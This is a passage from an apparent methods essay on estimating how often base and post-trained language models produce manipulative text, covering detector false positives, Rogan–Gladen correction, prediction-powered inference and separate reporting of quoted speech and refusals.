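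For base-model continuations, technique detectors that mark passages are more useful than detectors that label whole texts. If a detector marks "lose everything", a researcher can check whether the phrase is inside quotation marks. Rare techniques and techniques that depend on a long argument will remain hard to count, especially if the argument breaks off.

Phishing detectors suit a narrower set of openings. Most were trained only on emails, so their scores for a short story have no clear meaning. Even on emails, a threshold set on one collection can produce far too many false alarms on another. They are most useful for picking out possible requests for money, passwords or access for a person to read.

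An LLM judge is the most flexible option because it can be instructed to distinguish a threat from a description of one. But judges that do well on clear cases can perform close to chance on borderline ones. Performance also varies by model. In *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026), Claude Sonnet scored 0.89 on loaded language and GPT-3.5 scored 0.49. Like the trained detectors, the models did poorly on clichés and bandwagon appeals. The paper suggests combining models with different strengths.

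### Most flags could be false alarms

Suppose 2% of a base model's continuations are manipulative. A detector finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. In 10,000 continuations, we would expect:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Harmless | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 11.4% of the texts, nearly six times the true rate, and only 14% of its flags are right.

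If researchers know the detector's error rates, they can correct the total. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard method in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from screening results. As before, *q* is the share of texts flagged, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate. If no text were manipulative, the detector would flag a share *f*. If all of them were, it would flag a share *r*. The estimate is how far *q* lies along the way from *f* to *r*, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes in this form:

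$$\hat{m} = \frac{q - f}{r - f} = \frac{0.114 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = 0.02$$

The correction recovers the true 2%, but it is very sensitive to errors in the false-positive rate.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| 9% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 2.0% |
| 11% | 0.6% |
| 12% | Below zero |

Recall matters much less, since assuming 70% or 90% instead of 80% would change the estimate only to 2.3% or 1.8%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for rare content in general. It also warns that the correction can be wrong if the validation sample doesn't properly represent items that are harder to label. For example, a validation set of news articles would not show how often a detector flags advice on fraud.

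People would have to label about 3,500 harmless texts to measure a detector's false-positive rate of 10% to within one percentage point. If they labelled 3,500 random continuations, they could estimate the manipulation rate to within about half a point without using the detector. Correcting for the detector's errors saves work only if the same error rates apply to many models.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge that found no failures in one batch of conversations with an AI agent, although the batch contained some. No correction could recover the true rate, because there were no flags to adjust. A technique detector might similarly find nothing in a thousand letters that mislead by omission, and we could infer almost nothing from that result about how many misleading letters there were.

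### How post-training could appear to reduce manipulation

Now suppose a developer post-trains the base model. The new model writes manipulative text just as often, and the detector still finds 80% of it. But its harmless text is calmer, so the false-positive rate falls from 10% to 5%.

| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative texts | 2% | 2% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 5% |
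| Flagged texts | 11.4% | 6.5% |
| Corrected with the model's own error rates | 2% | 2% |
| Corrected with the base model's error rates | 2% | −5% |

The share of flagged texts falls by 43%, which the developer could easily mistake for a success of post-training. Reusing the base model's error rates makes the mistake worse. The estimate becomes −5%, which is impossible. Researchers often replace negative estimates with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does in a study of scientific peer review, so post-training would appear to have eliminated manipulation.

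The change in false positives is plausible, since the detector Jose and colleagues tested flagged from 0% to 24.5% of neutral articles, depending on which model wrote them. False positives could also change in the other direction. If post-training made harmless messages warmer and more flattering, a detector that reacts to warmth would wrongly flag more of them, and post-training would appear to have increased manipulation.

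*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found a similar problem with toxicity scores. It applied several methods to make a language model less toxic and had people rate the results. The methods did reduce toxicity, but after the strongest ones, most of the texts that Perspective still scored as likely toxic were false positives, many of which mentioned an identity group. A high score was therefore weaker evidence of toxicity than it had been for the original model.

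*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which such errors reversed a comparison. An LLM judge marked answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 to biology questions. The questions have known answers, so Fiedler could compare the judge's result with the truth.

| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
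| Judge's answers, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Gemma was the better model, but it scored well below Qwen on the judge's uncorrected answers, and the shared correction nearly tripled the apparent gap. The judge was much better at marking Qwen's answers. Fiedler measures this by subtracting the false-positive rate from recall, which gives 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by this difference, so a small value magnifies any error in the rates. PPI++, a method that combines human labels with the judge's answers, correctly ranked Gemma ahead, but its interval didn't contain the true difference.

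Checking that the judge is about equally good on both models isn't always enough. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost tied, Fiedler found no clear difference in the judge's quality, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. That judge was assessing correctness rather than manipulation, but the arithmetic of the correction is the same for both tasks.

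### Choosing openings and generating text

A sound study would first fix a set of openings from several genres, such as news, speeches, work emails, fraud advice and fiction. Choosing them at random within each genre, without looking at what comes next, would avoid the bias in Gehman and colleagues' human baseline. Openings of a few hundred words would usually establish the genre more clearly than half a sentence. Taking them from texts published after the models' training data ended would prevent the models from reciting the original.

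Every model would continue the same openings, and the researchers would cut the human continuations to the same length as the models'. They could then test whether a model's continuations are more manipulative than the human ones. If 30% of the human continuations of scam emails contain a threat, a base model whose continuations contain one 30% of the time is predicting the genre accurately.

Post-trained models complicate the comparison because they don't always continue a text. Milička and colleagues found that such models tended to treat an opening as a problem to solve, for instance by summarizing it, so the researchers added an instruction to continue in the same style. The base models needed no instruction. A difference between base and post-trained continuations could therefore come from post-training or from the instruction. Running the post-trained model both with the instruction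 and as a plain text predictor would help separate these effects.

Refusals need their own category. Reinhart and colleagues kept only the 8,290 of 12,000 texts for which every model had produced a usable continuation. That filter is reasonable in a study of grammar, but in a study of manipulation it would remove many of the openings most likely to produce manipulative text.

### Human labels and prediction-powered inference

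People would then label samples of flagged and unflagged text from each model, and from the human continuations, without knowing the source or the detector's answer. In the earlier example, a good division of 2,000 labels would be 800 flagged and 1,200 unflagged texts. If 14% of the flagged sample and 0.45% of the unflagged sample are manipulative, the overall estimate is

$$0.114 \times 0.14 + 0.886 \times 0.0045 \approx 0.02$$

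This calculation doesn't use error rates from any other model. The margin of error would be about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 if people labelled 2,000 randomly chosen texts. The sample of unflagged texts is essential because a fifth of the manipulative texts are unflagged. If the researchers generate several continuations of each opening, the real margins will be wider, because continuations of the same opening resemble each other. The researchers can account for this by resampling whole openings when they calculate intervals.

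Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a more general way to combine a small number of human labels with many machine predictions. The original method can give wider intervals than the human labels alone if the predictions are poor. A later version, *PPI++* (2023), avoids this by giving a poor detector less weight. For a randomly labelled sample, the estimate is

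$$\hat{m} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(q_{\text{all}} - q_{\text{sample}})$$

Here *ȳ* is the share of the sample that people labeled manipulative. The two *q* terms are the shares of the whole collection and of the sample that the detector flags, and λ is the detector's weight.

Suppose people label 1,000 continuations and find 23 manipulative ones, or 2.3%. The detector flags 13% of this sample but only 11.4% of the whole collection, so the sample probably contains slightly too many manipulative texts. With the error rates in the earlier example, the best weight is about 0.14, and the estimate becomes

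$$0.023 + 0.14 \times (0.114 - 0.130) \approx 0.021$$

The original method uses a weight of 1, which would lower the estimate to 0.7%. This adjustment is far too large for a detector whose flags are mostly wrong.

Even with the best weight, this detector helps only about as much as labelling 10% more texts. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would help more than doubling the number of labels would. Prediction-powered inference therefore can't make a weak detector very useful. It also can't correct poor labels, so if the labellers disagree about what counts as manipulation, their disagreement will affect the estimate.

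### Testing style and request separately

Minimally edited text pairs can show why a detector's flags change. The researchers take a continuation and alter either its style or its request, leaving everything else as similar as possible. Here is an invented set:

| | Plain style | Warm style |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a password | "Send me your password before noon." | "Thank you so much for all your help! Could you send me your password before noon?" |
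| Asks for a lunch order | "Send me your lunch order before noon." | "Thank you so much for all your help! Could you send me your lunch order before noon?" |

A phishing detector should give the password requests much higher scores than the lunch orders, in either style. If the warm lunch order scores much higher than the plain one, the detector is reacting to warmth, and a friendlier model will trigger more false alarms. Researchers could make such sets from each model's continuations to find the cause of some errors, but they couldn't use them to estimate how common those errors are, because the edited texts aren't a random sample.

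Using several detectors is another check. If post-training halves the flags from a phishing detector but not those from an LLM judge with a similar definition, the difference might be due to style. Agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems, because both may react to the same words. When the detectors disagree, or when all their flag rates change together, researchers should rely on the human labels.

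### Reporting techniques, requests and quotations separately

A single manipulation score would combine largely unrelated things. The study should at least distinguish persuasion techniques used directly in the text, deceptive requests, and either of these in quoted or fictional speech. A classifier could do some of this sorting. Ma and colleagues trained one on 200 hand-labelled scam reports to recognize whether a report contained the scammer's own words, and it reached an F1 of 0.97. Attributing each word to a speaker is harder, especially if the continuation never closes its quotation marks.

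The results might look like this (the numbers are invented, and each text counts only once):

| | Human continuations | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique in the text's own voice, no deceptive request | 14% | 15% | 18% |
| Deceptive request | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Only in quoted or fictional speech | 6% | 10% | 3% |
| Refused or unusable | 0% | 4% | 8% |

The post-trained model uses more techniques in its own voice than either people or the base model do, even though its total across the first three rows is 21%, the same as for people and below the base model's 26%. The base model's excess comes almost entirely from quoted and fictional speech, so the matching totals don't mean that post-training brought the model back to the human level. The post-trained model's lack of deceptive requests looks like an improvement, but the researchers would still have to check which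 openings it refused to continue. If most of them came from scam emails, the model may have learned to recognize scams and decline to write them, which is useful but is little evidence of how it behaves when an opening looks innocent.
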